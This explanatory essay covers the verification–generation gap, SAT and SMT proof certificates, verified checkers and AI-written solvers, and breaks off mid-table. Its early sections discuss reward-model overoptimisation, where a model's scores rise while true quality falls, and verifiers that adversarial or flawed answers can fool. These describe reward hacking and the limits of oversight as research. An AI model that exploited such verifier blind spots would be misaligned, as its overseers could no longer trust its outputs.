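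A simple way to use a verifier is to generate many answers and keep the one it scores highest. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) measures how often this method misses a correct answer that the model generated. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions 50 times. At least one answer is correct for 90 of the questions, but the verifier picks a correct answer for only 70. The paper defines the generation-verification gap as the difference between these two rates, which is 20 percentage points in this example. A perfect verifier would reduce the gap to zero. The term can mislead, because a large gap means the verifier is bad at recognising correct answers, not that checking is easy.

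*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports a simulation of the same procedure, with 20,000 trials per setting. The simulation set the correlation between the verifier's scores and the true quality of the answers. At a correlation of 0.5, selecting by score from 4,096 answers achieved 50.2% of the improvement a perfect verifier would have achieved. If quality follows a bell curve, a verifier with that correlation needs nearly 600 answers to match what a perfect one achieves with 10.

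In that simulation, generating more answers still improved the results because the verifier's errors were random noise. Real errors can have patterns. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that causes the verifier to score it as exceptionally good. If any of the answers has this flaw, the verifier will choose a flawed one. The chance of that is about 1% with 10 answers and about 98% with 4,096, so generating more answers makes the result worse even though the verifier is the same.

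Training can have the same effect, because rewarding a model for high scores makes every feature that raises the score more common, including those that only fool the verifier. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2023), who optimised against a fixed reward model and compared its scores with those of a separate "gold" standard. The fixed model's scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose at first and then fell. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* concludes that every learned or human substitute for a formal checker fails under enough optimisation. The experiment supports this for fixed reward models, but developers can also retrain a verifier on the answers that fooled it. Retraining may postpone the failure, though it doesn't make the verifier sound.

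A better generator can be harder to check even if nobody trains it against the verifier. *Variation in Verification* (2025) kept GPT-4o as the verifier and varied the model that produced the answers, in three domains. Filtering by the verifier helped most when the generator was weak to medium in strength, and it let some of these models close much of the gap with stronger ones. This is probably partly because strong models make fewer mistakes to correct, and their remaining mistakes may also look more like correct answers. GPT-4o is an old model by now. A stronger verifier would presumably help most with stronger generators, but someone would have to keep improving it as generators improve, whereas a proof checker can check a better prover's work without being improved.

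It is also unclear how often language models are better at checking answers than producing them. A model can check a Sudoku by looking at its rows, columns and boxes, but to confirm someone's birthplace it can only consult its memory again. An earlier measurement with Qwen-2 found no advantage for checking on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. *The Future of Facts* (2026) taught models invented facts under controlled conditions and found an advantage, but only when the models' exposure to the facts in training fell within a certain range. It attributes the earlier result to how well Qwen-2 already knew the facts. It also cites work on another kind of task in which models were better at producing answers than checking them, and a theory that the two abilities converge when a model repeatedly trains on its own judgements.

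Learned verifiers are still useful alongside symbolic checkers. A language model can rank 1,000 candidate proofs so that a proof checker checks the most promising ones first. A bad ranking can only waste time or leave a valid proof unchecked, because every accepted proof must still pass the checker.

### Is verification easier in general?

AI safety researchers disagree about how far the asymmetry extends. Some hope to give AI systems work that people can check but couldn't do. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike gives the example of a large program written by a language model. People are bad at finding all the bugs in code, but they can much more easily tell whether a possible bug is real if another model points it out.

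In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth disputes the general principle that checking an answer is easier than finding it. He argues that people derive the principle from NP, a class of problems defined as having solutions that are easy to check, which makes the reasoning circular. His counterexample is programs that halt, meaning that they finish instead of running for ever. Anyone can write such a program, but no method can tell for every program whether it halts.

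Several replies say this comparison is unfair because the writer may choose any convenient program, while the checker has to cope with all programs. One commenter suggests asking the writer for a proof as well and returning any program whose proof is missing or too hard to check. Another argues formally that, for a fixed yes/no question, checking can't be harder than finding if the checker may choose what counts as a certificate, because the checker can ignore the certificate and run the finder's method. P ≠ NP is a substantial claim because it implies that, for some questions, checking is far easier than finding by any method.

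Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, answers from everyday experience. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into it. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches high and gets one too close to six inches to measure easily, he can ask for a higher pile.

Wentworth replies that these checks are easy only because they are allowed to miss things. If reviewers faced death for overlooking an error, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. An adversary makes checking harder because it looks for the cases the checker will miss, so the checker has to work for every possible input. Christiano grants that certifying arbitrary software as secure is much harder than writing secure software. But he thinks that a meaningful chance of being caught is often enough when people delegate work, and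 that a real vulnerability is easy to confirm once someone points it out.

The two claims are more compatible than the exchange suggests. A working attack is a short certificate that a vulnerability exists, but the absence of vulnerabilities is a "never" claim, which may have no short certificate. Christiano's method therefore supports finding flaws more strongly than it supports declaring that none are left. One commenter similarly objects that people can keep fixing the problems an AI reports without ever having a reason to believe it when it reports none.

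Christiano asks for examples of vulnerabilities that remain hard to confirm even after someone has explained them. He had looked at entries to the Underhanded C contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found the malicious behaviour fairly easy to recognise once explained. Wentworth thinks the lack of known examples is weak evidence, since people would mostly fail to notice them. Christiano replies that software allows a test that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, because whoever claims to have found a vulnerability can use it to attack the system. This is a good answer for software, but it helps less with a research plan or a policy, where the test may come years later or not at all.

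### Three costs

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth's best guess was that Christiano considers verification generally easy and therefore expects that people can delegate much of the work of making AI safe to AI systems. Wentworth himself believes that most things in his house are worse than they could be in ways he didn't notice when he bought them. He couldn't, for example, write a formal test of which fridge is best for him by his long-term values.

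Some commenters point out that "easier" doesn't mean "easy". A buyer may miss a fridge's faults and still find it far easier to judge fridges than to build one. Another commenter observes that the fridge isn't a hard problem in the complexity theory sense. Nobody has stated it as a computational problem, so its difficulty doesn't come from the amount of computation.

That observation distinguishes three kinds of effort that people in the debate tend to conflate: checking a claim, producing its certificate, and stating the right claim.

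| Claim | Checking it with a certificate | Producing the certificate | Stating the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| This 2,000-digit number is the product of two primes | Quick: multiply the factors and test that they are prime | Trivial for whoever chose the primes, otherwise practically impossible | Easy |
| No assignment makes this formula true | Takes time in proportion to a certificate that may be huge | Sometimes quick, sometimes infeasible | Easy once the formula exists |
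| This program halts on every input | Usually quick if a formal proof comes with it | Often easy for a program written with the proof in mind, impossible to automate for all programs | Easy |
| This fridge is the best one for me | No formal check exists | Nobody knows what would count | Nobody knows how |

Wentworth's halting example is about how hard it is to produce a certificate. The writer of a program usually knows why it halts, but a customer who receives only the program has to work that out again. The customer can avoid this problem by accepting only programs that come with a proof. Proof-carrying code applies this principle by attaching a proof that the program is safe to run. A commenter on Wentworth's first essay gives a simpler example. Many websites don't let users submit HTML, the language of web pages, because it is hard to tell whether it is harmless. Instead, they accept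 a more limited notation that is easier to make safe. Such rules make checking easier but are incomplete, meaning that they exclude some harmless submissions.

Stronger models mainly make certificates easier to produce, and do less to make the right claim easier to state. Wentworth imagines an AI that gives him a formal proof that a certain fridge is the best one for him. A checker could confirm every step, but he doesn't understand his own values well enough to tell whether the proof starts from correct assumptions about them. Christiano's remedy of returning unsatisfactory work doesn't help here, because nothing prompts the customer to return it.

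Wentworth argues that a single property is enough to block delegation if people's survival depends on it and they can't check it. He doesn't claim that most important properties are hard to verify. Complexity theory can't be used to determine whether AI systems have such a property. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* notes that engineers need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while checking that the site works is quick. But a few minutes of clicking confirms only that the site works in the cases someone tried. "No user can ever read another user's private messages" is a separate claim about the same code, and someone has to think of it before any checker can test it.

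## Certificates for SAT solvers

Engineers can turn many "never" claims about hardware into formulas. To show that a lift never moves with its doors open, they write a formula of true/false variables that has a solution exactly if the controller's circuit allows this fault. If a SAT solver answers "satisfiable", it also gives a solution, which anyone can test by substituting it into the formula. An answer of "unsatisfiable" means that the fault cannot occur, but it comes with no solution to test.

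In the PB'26 competition (2026), a contest for solvers of a related kind of problem, a program checks every solution that a solver returns. But the only check on an "unsatisfiable" answer is whether another solver has found a solution, and the results page carries a warning that such answers are unreliable.

Without a certificate, the user has to trust the solver's code. Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* that leading solvers have hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Libal and Steele (2017) note in *Determinism in the Certification of UNSAT Proofs* that Lingeling, a solver used extensively in industry, turned out to have a bug after years of use.

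### Reverse unit propagation

SAT solvers work on lists of *clauses*. A clause joins variables or their negations, called literals, with "or", and a solution has to make every clause true. This formula has four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Each clause rules out one of the four ways to give values to x and y, so there is no solution.

A solver guesses a value and follows the consequences instead of going through every combination. If it guesses that x is false, clause 1 forces y to be true, but then every literal in clause 2 is false. The solver concludes that x must be true and adds the clause "x" to its list. Setting a value because a clause has only one literal left is called *unit propagation*.

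The simplest certificate lists the clauses that the solver learned, in order, ending with the *empty clause*, which has no literals and so can never be true. The checker tests each learned clause by *reverse unit propagation* (RUP). It sets all the clause's literals to false and propagates. If this makes every literal of some earlier clause false, then every solution of the earlier clauses also satisfies the new one. Once the empty clause passes this test, the original formula cannot have a solution.

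Unit propagation is a weak form of reasoning. In the example, the empty clause would fail the test if it came first, because all four clauses have two literals and so none of them forces a value. The learned clause "x" forces x to be true, which lets propagation start. A certificate therefore has to contain enough intermediate clauses for unit propagation to verify each step up to the empty clause.

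Earlier certificates used *resolution*, a rule that combines two clauses containing the same variable with opposite signs. For example, it derives "x" from "x or y" and "x or not y". Resolution proofs are easy to check, but a solver has to record every resolution step. The annual SAT Competition, in which developers compare their solvers, eventually dropped these formats. *Certified UNSAT* (2020), a page on the competition's site, explains that no recent entrant had wanted to use them because the proofs were too complicated to produce and took up too much space. A RUP certificate is easier to produce because the solver mainly has to print clauses it learns anyway.

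### DRAT, where the checker searches

DRAT, the competition's only permitted format in 2014, adds two features to RUP. The first is a line that deletes a clause. Solvers regularly delete learned clauses that are no longer useful, and the checker saves time and memory by deleting them too. Deletion cannot make a false refutation pass, because removing clauses never makes a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

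The second feature allows some clauses that do not follow from the earlier ones. A clause C containing a literal ℓ has the RAT property if, for every earlier clause D that contains ¬ℓ (the negation of ℓ), the clause

C ∨ (D without ¬ℓ)

passes the RUP test. Adding C may then remove some solutions, but it cannot remove all of them. To see why, suppose a solution of the earlier clauses makes C false, and change ℓ to true. Now C is true, and the change can only harm clauses that contain ¬ℓ. Let D be one of these. The old solution satisfied C or the rest of D, since that clause passed the test, and it did not satisfy C. It therefore satisfied the rest of D, which still holds after the change.

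If a formula's only clause is "x or y", the clause "x" doesn't follow from it, because y alone could be true. But no clause contains "not x", so setting x to true can't make any clause false, and the checker accepts "x". Steps like this let a solver certify *symmetry breaking*, in which it examines only one of several solutions that differ by swapping interchangeable parts.

The DRAT certificate for the four-clause formula has two lines, "x" and the empty clause. The checker must itself work out that clauses 1 and 2 justify the first line. This is easy here, but a single step may require thousands of propagations, each of which starts with a search for a clause that has one literal left (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016, *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*). Checkers use special data structures to speed up this search, but it often remains slow. The 2025 SAT Competition allowed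 solvers 5,000 seconds per formula and checkers 45,000. The organisers' report, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025), notes that checking usually takes about as long as solving.

The search also makes the checker harder to trust. Libal and Steele object that such a checker is itself a theorem prover, with non-trivial code that may contain bugs.

### LRAT, where each step names its clauses

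Cruz-Filipe and colleagues introduced the LRAT format, which removes the search. Every clause has a number, and each new clause comes with *hints*, the numbers of the clauses that justify it, in the order the checker should use them. If 1 stands for x and 2 for y, the whole refutation is as follows.

| Clause number | New clause | Hints | Line in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | x | 1, 2 | 5 1 0 1 2 0 |
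| 6 | empty | 5, 3, 4 | 6 0 5 3 4 0 |

In the file, the first zero on each line ends the clause and the second ends the hints.

For clause 5, the checker sets x to false. The first hint is "x or y", which has only y left, so y becomes true. The second hint is "x or not y", and both of its literals are now false, so the checker accepts clause 5.

Clause 6 is the empty clause, so the checker has no literals to set to false. Clause 5 forces x to be true, and clause 3, "not x or y", then forces y to be true. This makes both literals in clause 4, "not x or not y", false. The checker therefore accepts the empty clause and reports that the formula is unsatisfiable.

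If the first line wrongly named clauses 1 and 3, the checker would reject it, because clause 3 is already true when x is false and so yields no contradiction. The clause "x" does follow from the formula, but a checker that does no search will not try other hints. Bad hints can therefore make the checker reject a correct answer, but not accept a wrong one.

For steps like these, such a checker needs a numbered table of clauses, a record of the current values and a loop that goes through the hints. RAT steps need hints for each clause that contains the opposite literal, and the checker also has to confirm that none of those clauses is missing. The program makes no strategic decisions, so people can prove it correct in a proof assistant with moderate effort. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues wrote verified LRAT checkers in two of them, Coq (now called Rocq) and ACL2. The main theorem about the Coq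 version is, in outline,

for all F and w: check(F, w) = true → F is unsatisfiable

where F is the formula and w the certificate. The theorem covers every possible w, including random text.

At first a separate program produced the hints. The solver wrote a DRAT proof, a fast unverified checker searched through it and recorded the clauses it used, and the verified checker read the result. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues expected that writing LRAT directly would slow solvers down considerably. The solver CaDiCaL has written LRAT directly since 2023, according to *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026), and a checker can now start while the solver is still running.

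A checker can also be too simple to be useful. Libal and Steele built one with a trusted core of a few dozen lines of Prolog, hoping that programmers of any skill level could understand and rewrite it. At the time, the checker could certify only small examples.

### Three verified checkers

Verified checkers differ in how much of their software has been proved correct. The proof for cake_lpr, in the proof assistant HOL4, extends down to the machine code that the processor runs. lrat_isa accepts only RUP steps and deletions, and its proof, in Isabelle, extends down to an intermediate code that an unverified program must then translate. The third checker is part of the standard Lean distribution, which uses it to prove facts about fixed-length numbers. Its proof covers the program as written in Lean, but the Lean compiler is unverified.

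Szeider ran all three, along with the unverified reference checker lrat-check, on a 276 MB certificate for a network-colouring problem. He ran the Lean checker inside his own tool, lrat-catcher.

| Checker | Proof of correctness | CPU time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| lrat-check | None | 2.77 s | 0.04 GB |
| lrat_isa | Down to intermediate code | 0.72 s | 0.03 GB |
| cake_lpr | Down to machine code | 8.26 s | 8.93 GB |
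| Lean's checker in lrat-catcher | The Lean program only | 10.8 s | 1.58 GB |

The fastest of the four checkers is verified, so a correctness proof doesn't have to make a checker slow. The comparison slightly favours lrat_isa because it and lrat-catcher read a compact binary version of the certificate, while the other two read text.

### What the SAT Competition requires

The SAT Competition has had a category for certified answers since 2005. It began requiring certificates in its tracks for unsatisfiable formulas in 2013 and from every entrant to its Main track in 2020.

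The 2026 rules in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* give Main track solvers 5,000 seconds and 32 GB of memory per formula and require certificates for both satisfiable and unsatisfiable answers. Entrants choose their checker, and SAT Competition's *Output Format* links to documentation for four verified systems, one of them built on cake_lpr. A single wrong answer or wrong certificate disqualifies a solver, according to SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*. In 2025, a formula counted as unsolved if the checker ran out of time. Solvers whose methods cannot yet produce certificates can enter a separate Experimental track.

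The competition now has sub-tracks for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, which follow the rules of their parent track. In the Main track, a language model can therefore write the whole solver without anyone having to trust its code.

Heule, Iser and colleagues (2024) report in *SAT Competition 2024* that the checkers found no wrong certificates that year, although some proofs took too long to check. This doesn't show that the requirement has become unnecessary, because developers know that one wrong certificate will disqualify them and can run the same checkers on their solvers before they enter.

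The fastest solvers, those in the Parallel track, use many processor cores at once and still need to give evidence only for "satisfiable" answers. The track's 2026 winner, an entry based on Mallob, a solver from the research group SAtRes, solved 300 formulas within 1,000 seconds each, while the best Main track solver solved 276 within 5,000 seconds. The group also entered a version that checked its proofs as it ran. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports that this version did significantly worse. Part of the difference may be because it also used different solvers internally.

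Proofs from parallel solvers are harder to check because the processes exchange learned clauses, so a clause derived by one process may depend on another's work. The group has since developed a proof format that many processes can write and check together. SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026) also announces the first formally verified program that checks these solvers' proofs while the solvers run.

### Certificates of hundreds of terabytes

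In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to settle the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. They showed that if you colour the numbers from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, some three numbers with a² + b² = c² must have the same colour. The DRAT proof took up almost 200 TB, which few people can store. A certificate can be checked only as long as somebody keeps it, and Szeider found in August 2026 that the project's link to a 68 GB archive, which held only the list of cases, no longer worked.

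The empty-hexagon theorem poses the same difficulty. It states that any 30 points in the plane, no three of them on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. Heule and Manfred Scheucher proved this with a SAT solver in 2024. A later project formalised the result in Lean, but the certificates went straight from the solver to cake_lpr, and nobody stored them. The project added only the verdict to Lean, as an axiom, which is a statement accepted without proof.

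Szeider's lrat-catcher turns the certificate into a Lean theorem instead. Other proofs can then use it, and Lean records exactly which formula the theorem is about. Szeider solved the empty-hexagon problem again and streamed 174 TB of certificates into Lean without storing any of them.

Like the original computation, this one began by splitting the problem into cases. There were 312,418, each with fixed values for some of the variables. The solver refuted each case separately, and one further certificate shows that no case is missing. In the four-clause formula, the cases could be "x is true" and "x is false". They cover every assignment because no assignment can violate both, which is itself a claim that a small formula is unsatisfiable.

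For each case, the solver passes its certificate directly to Lean while writing it. Lean's checker processes one block of lines at a time and keeps only its current table of clauses. Szeider proved in Lean that if the check succeeds, the formula is unsatisfiable, whatever data the checker received. In tests, he damaged snapshots, stored certificates and streams in thirteen ways, and Lean never produced a theorem.

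The table of clauses can still become large. Each clause is stored at the position given by its number, and deleting a clause leaves its position empty. On a 491 GB certificate, the checker needed 23.0 GB of memory, although it never had more than 0.20% of all the added clauses in use at once. Szeider's tool can periodically close the gaps and renumber the remaining clauses, which reduced the memory to 3.67 GB but increased the CPU time by 45%. Loading the whole certificate at once would take nearly 8 TB of memory, at about 16 GB per gigabyte of certificate.

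As the table above shows, producing a Lean theorem takes about 15 times as much CPU time as getting a verdict from lrat_isa. But solving takes much longer than checking. For the empty-hexagon problem, Szeider estimates that the checking used about a fifth as much CPU time as the solving.

A false theorem could still result from an error in any of these components:

- Lean's kernel and its three standard axioms
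- Lean's compiler and the supporting code that runs compiled programs, because the check runs as a compiled program and the kernel accepts the result without repeating it
- 171 lines of code that read the incoming data
- for the empty hexagon, the translation of the geometry into a formula, which Szeider took from the earlier project

The solver is not on this list, and neither is the certificate.

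All 312,418 cases passed, but Szeider doesn't claim to have the full theorem in Lean. The version of the tool he used gave every incoming stream the same name, so Lean's records of the separate checks contradict one another when combined. The current version avoids this, but he would have to solve all the cases again to use it because no certificates remain. He obtained complete theorems for other problems. The largest is that 312 is the smallest n for which every red-and-blue colouring of the numbers 1 to n contains three evenly spaced red numbers or 18 evenly spaced blue ones. It took 25.9 TB of certificates, 4,045 hours of CPU time for solving and 1,087 hours for the import.

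### Short facts with long proofs

Ten pigeons cannot each have a separate hole if there are only nine holes. A SAT encoding of this problem has a variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. Ten clauses require each pigeon to be in some hole, and 405 more prevent any two pigeons from sharing one. In Szeider's tests, the certificate that this formula is unsatisfiable was 63.4 MB.

Armin Haken proved in 1985 that even the shortest resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle grow exponentially with the number of holes. RUP certificates also grow exponentially, because a step with k hints can be replaced by at most k − 1 resolution steps. Neither a better solver nor a faster checker can avoid this growth if the certificate uses only these steps.

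The difficulty disappears in a proof system that can count. Each pair of a pigeon and a hole gets the value 1 if the pigeon is in the hole and 0 if it isn't. The total is at least 10 because each pigeon contributes at least 1, but it is also at most 9 because each hole contributes at most 1, which is a contradiction. Deriving the limit for each hole from the 405 clauses takes more steps, but their number grows only as a power of the number of holes. VeriPB, one of the systems that the SAT Competition offers, works with inequalities of this kind. *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB for the SAT Competition 2026* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2026) describes its formally verified backend. RAT steps can also help, because they let a proof define new variables. In 1976, Stephen Cook found short pigeonhole proofs that use such definitions.

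Haken's result therefore applies to one proof system. It is not known whether any system has short proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas, which is the question of whether NP equals coNP. Even where a short proof exists, the solver still has to find it. Developers make progress by adding specific techniques, such as the symmetry-breaking tool in the solver that won the Main track in 2026. Each technique needs a proof format that can express it and a checker for that format.

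### The formula and the question

A valid certificate doesn't show that the formula encodes the intended problem. Suppose the engineer who encodes the lift's controller makes a typing error that requires a sensor to be both on and off. The formula is then unsatisfiable whatever the doors do, so the solver produces a correct certificate and every verified checker accepts it, even though the lift may still move with its doors open.

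In *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations*, Bright, Keita and Stevens (2025) accept this limit but argue that an encoding usually requires less trust than search code. They used a SAT solver to repeat a 2010 search for certain pairs of ten-by-ten grids and confirmed its results. Mathematicians often guard against bugs by writing two independent search programs, but Bright and colleagues cite cases in which even a search checked this way missed something. An encoding only has to describe what counts as a solution. Theirs also excluded symmetrical copies to save time, and each exclusion needs a mathematical argument that no essentially different solution is lost.

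Szeider's remedy is to write the encoding in Lean and prove there that if the formula is unsatisfiable, the original mathematical statement is true. One of his examples counts the smallest sets of queens that attack every square of a chessboard. For the 16 × 16 board, a standard online encyclopedia of number sequences lists 43 essentially different arrangements. A SAT-based search in 2025 found 371, and Szeider's theorem confirms that number. An error in the encoding would have made the Lean proof fail. The reader still has to judge whether the Lean statement describes the chess problem correctly. For the lift, the statement would also have to describe the circuit.

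## Certificates for SMT solvers and program verifiers

True/false variables are enough to describe a lift's circuit, but most claims about programs involve numbers, lists and statements about every element of a list. Program verifiers therefore rely on SMT solvers, whose certificates must justify more than SAT certificates do.

*Sundance* (Shah, Jones et al., 2026) works through an example from Verus, which verifies Rust programs. A function goes through a list *a* of whole numbers and returns a number, *ub*, that is at least as large as every element. The programmer adds a *loop invariant*, a condition that has to hold at the start of every round of the loop. Here the condition is that *ub* is at least as large as every element seen so far. Verus has to show that no round can break it, so it uses the solver to search for a counterexample in which the condition holds before round *i* and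 fails after it. The simplified query has fewer than 30 lines, but the original has about 6,000 because Verus adds axioms for lists and other standard constructs.

The refutation starts from the assumption that the condition fails after round i, which means some element a[j] seen so far is larger than the new *ub*. If j is less than i, the condition before the round applies to it, so a[j] is at most the old *ub*, which is at most the new one. Otherwise j is at least i and less than i + 1, so it equals i. The function has just compared a[i] with *ub* and kept the larger, so a[j] is again at most the new *ub*. Both cases contradict the assumption.

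The SAT solver inside the SMT solver only divides the problem into cases. It treats "j < i" as a true-or-false variable and does no arithmetic. Other components supply the rest of the argument as additional clauses. An LRAT certificate could show that the clauses cannot all be true, but not that the added clauses are correct.

### What an SMT certificate has to justify

Many of the added clauses are *theory lemmas*, which hold because of what the symbols mean. Suppose a query contains x + y ≤ 2, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 1, and the SAT solver tries making all three true. The arithmetic component answers with a clause stating that at least one of them is false. To justify the clause, it supplies one multiplier for each inequality, in this case 1, 1 and 1. The checker writes the inequalities in the same direction, multiplies and adds:

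x + y ≤ 2
−x ≤ −2
−y ≤ −1
sum: 0 ≤ −1

The sum is false, so the three inequalities cannot all hold. This is a *Farkas certificate*. The checker only has to confirm that no multiplier is negative, that the variables cancel and that the remaining statement about numbers is false. If the first inequality were 2x + 3y ≤ 6, the multipliers 1, 2 and 3 would give the same result. Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution in the real numbers.

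Certificates for whole-number constraints also need rounding steps. No whole number satisfies both x > 0 and x < 1, but 1/2 does, so no multipliers can refute the pair. The certificate first needs a step that rounds x > 0 up to x ≥ 1. The step from "j is at least i and less than i + 1" to "j = i" depends on the same kind of rounding.

Solvers also simplify formulas before solving them, for example by rewriting 2(x + y) − 2y as 2x. If a solver makes a mistake at this stage, the rest of its proof may be valid but about the wrong formula. A checker can catch such mistakes by converting the original and simplified expressions to a standard form and comparing them.

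The solver used a *quantifier instance* when it applied "every element seen so far" to position j. Finding a useful instance among infinitely many can be hard, but checking this one only requires substituting j into the general statement.

The name j also needs justification. The solver may name an object that must exist, but the name has to be new. Suppose a query includes the statements that i = 3 and that some number is greater than 5. If the solver called this number i, it would derive a contradiction from two compatible statements.

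The RAT steps that SAT solvers use for symmetry breaking don't carry over to SMT, because the RAT rule treats atoms as independent variables. Suppose a formula's only clause is "n < 3". No clause contains the negation of "n > 5", so the rule would allow a solver to add "n > 5", which would make the satisfiable formula contradictory.

### Formats and their gaps

SAT solvers have largely settled on a few related proof formats, but SMT solvers differ too much internally to do the same. LFSC, a format used by cvc5's predecessor CVC4, handles this variety by keeping the proof rules separate from the checker. Developers write a solver's rules in a formal language for describing logics, and a general program checks each proof step against them. Supporting a new theory requires only new rules, but an incorrect rule can cause the checker to accept invalid proofs.

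cvc5's own format, the Cooperating Proof Calculus (CPC), takes a similar approach with more than 660 rules and a checker called Ethos. cvc5's *Proof format* explains that CPC follows the solver's internal reasoning and so treats some operators differently from SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers.

Alethe began as the format of another solver, veriT. *Alethe* (Schurr, Barbosa and colleagues, 2021) describes how the format lets solvers choose how much detail to record. A solver that derives a = d from a chain of equalities may write a = b, b = c and c = d, or write b = a, c = b and d = c and leave the checker to reverse them. The more detailed version is easier to check, but adding that level of detail to cvc5 took several months. *Carcara* (Andreotti and Barbosa) presents a program that checks Alethe proofs and can fill in missing detail. Schurr and colleagues warn that filling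 in a step can, in the worst case, be as hard as solving an SMT problem.

A proof assistant can instead rebuild the solver's proof from its own rules, so that its kernel checks every step. Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues did this for cvc5's Alethe proofs in Isabelle, which can now check SMT-LIB problems independently. *Lean-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) presents lean-smt, which does the same for CPC proofs in Lean. It covers about 200 of the CPC rules, mostly by matching each one to a theorem its developers proved in Lean. Even adding up inequalities, the last step of the Farkas example, needs nine theorems, because each of the two statements added may use <, ≤ or =.

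| Format or tool | Theories covered | What remains unchecked or trusted |
|---|---|---|
| LFSC | Those for which someone has written rules | The rules and the general checker |
| Alethe with Carcara | Functions, quantifiers and linear arithmetic, with bit-vectors planned in 2021 | An unverified checker |
| CPC with Ethos | More than Alethe | The rules, an unverified checker, and gaps in some proofs |
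| lean-smt | Functions, quantifiers and linear arithmetic, but not bit-vectors, floating-point numbers or strings | Lean's kernel, and gaps in some proofs |
| SMTCoq | Part of Alethe | The proof assistant Coq and its translation of the verified checker into a program |

The gaps are steps that the solver doesn't justify, known as *holes*. Mohamed and colleagues tested three of these checkers on 24,817 unsatisfiable problems from a 2024 solver competition. cvc5 produced about 21,600 proofs, of which Ethos accepted 21,196. But 3,178 of these contained holes, so Ethos checked a complete proof for only 18,018 problems. lean-smt did so for 14,099. SMTCoq accepted all 4,178 proofs from an old version of veriT, and none had holes. SMTCoq's developers proved the checker correct in advance, which makes it fast but means that they have to revise the correctness proof whenever the proof format changes.

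Producing proofs can also slow a solver down. Shah and colleagues ran the solver Z3 on 11,674 queries from the verifier Dafny, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. It solved 98.0% without producing proofs but only 66.5% when it had to produce them. On queries from F*, another verifier, the difference was negligible. Shah and colleagues write that program verifiers do not check solver proofs in practice.

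Their own solver, Sundance, records a proof for every "unsatisfiable" answer with little overhead. It has 13,612 lines of code, against about 519,000 for Z3, and its components communicate with the SAT solver only through clauses, so the proof is a record of those clauses. The format, eDRAT, comes from *Extending DRAT to SMT* (2024), which added theory lemmas to DRAT and used a checker partly verified in Lean. Sundance solved 73.7% of the Dafny queries, more than any other solver that produced proofs. The checker accepted all of its proofs in the evaluation except one, on which it ran out of time. The checker can now use other SMT solvers to confirm theory lemmas, but a user who relies on that has to trust those solvers.

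### When "unsatisfiable" is wrong

If a solver wrongly reports a counterexample, the programmer loses time looking for a bug that doesn't exist. If it wrongly answers "unsatisfiable", the verifier accepts faulty code without warning.

cvc5 had an error of the second kind in its solver for finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements, such as arithmetic modulo a large prime. Zero-knowledge programs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the data behind it, translate into equations over such fields. According to TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver*, the company's engineers were testing their verifier for these programs when cvc5 reported that a satisfiable formula had no solution. They reduced the formula to one equation:

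2w₀ + w₁ = 4

It has several solutions, including w₀ = 2 and w₁ = 0. The solver had treated the left-hand side as a two-digit binary number, which can be at most 3, so it ruled out a sum of 4. That would have been correct if both variables had to be 0 or 1, but the formula didn't require this, and the solver checked for it only after ruling out the sum. TBTL fixed the bug by moving six lines of code, and cvc5's developers adopted the fix on 27 February 2026.

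A sound certificate checker would have rejected this answer, because a proof that the sum cannot be 4 needs both variables to be 0 or 1. But the checker would have needed rules for finite fields, which lean-smt, for example, did not have in 2025.

Language models can now write solvers too, so the number of solvers that nobody has examined closely may grow. *LLM2SMT* (2026) describes a solver with no human-written code. Its developers had the AI agent export the solver's reasoning to Lean, where each theory lemma becomes a separate theorem. The query's assumptions become axioms, because Lean had difficulty even parsing a single theorem with thousands of assumptions.

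### Checkers written by AI agents

In the November preprint *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write the checkers as well. The agents, which ran mostly on Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the specifications, proofs and code. Philipp decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody read the code or the proofs.

For most certificate formats, the agents produced two checkers. Some first wrote a specification in Isabelle, proved a simple checker sound and used Isabelle to generate a program from that checker. Other agents then wrote a faster checker in Rust and verified it with Verus against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle definitions. After the reviews, software blocked the implementing agents from changing the specification. A "trust manifest" for each checker lists everything a user still has to trust.

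The agents also extended Z3 to write a certificate with each "unsatisfiable" answer. The certificate's steps include Farkas multipliers, chains of equalities, quantifier instances, rewrites and new names. Z3 marks any step it cannot justify as a hole, which always fails the check. The checker traces the final contradiction back through all the steps it depends on. It certifies the answer only if each of those steps passes and every assumption among them comes from the original query.

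Verus had used Z3 to verify the fast checkers, so the project also certified Z3's answers to Verus's queries. Both the fast checkers and the checkers generated by Isabelle examined these answers, because relying on the fast checkers alone would have been circular. Another program tested whether each query matched the intermediate code Verus had produced it from.

All 3,726 queries from 20 packages of Rust code passed. Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710, and a separate bit-vector checker certified the other 16.

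| Code that Verus verified | Queries | Time for Verus | Time for certification and matching |
|---|---|---|---|
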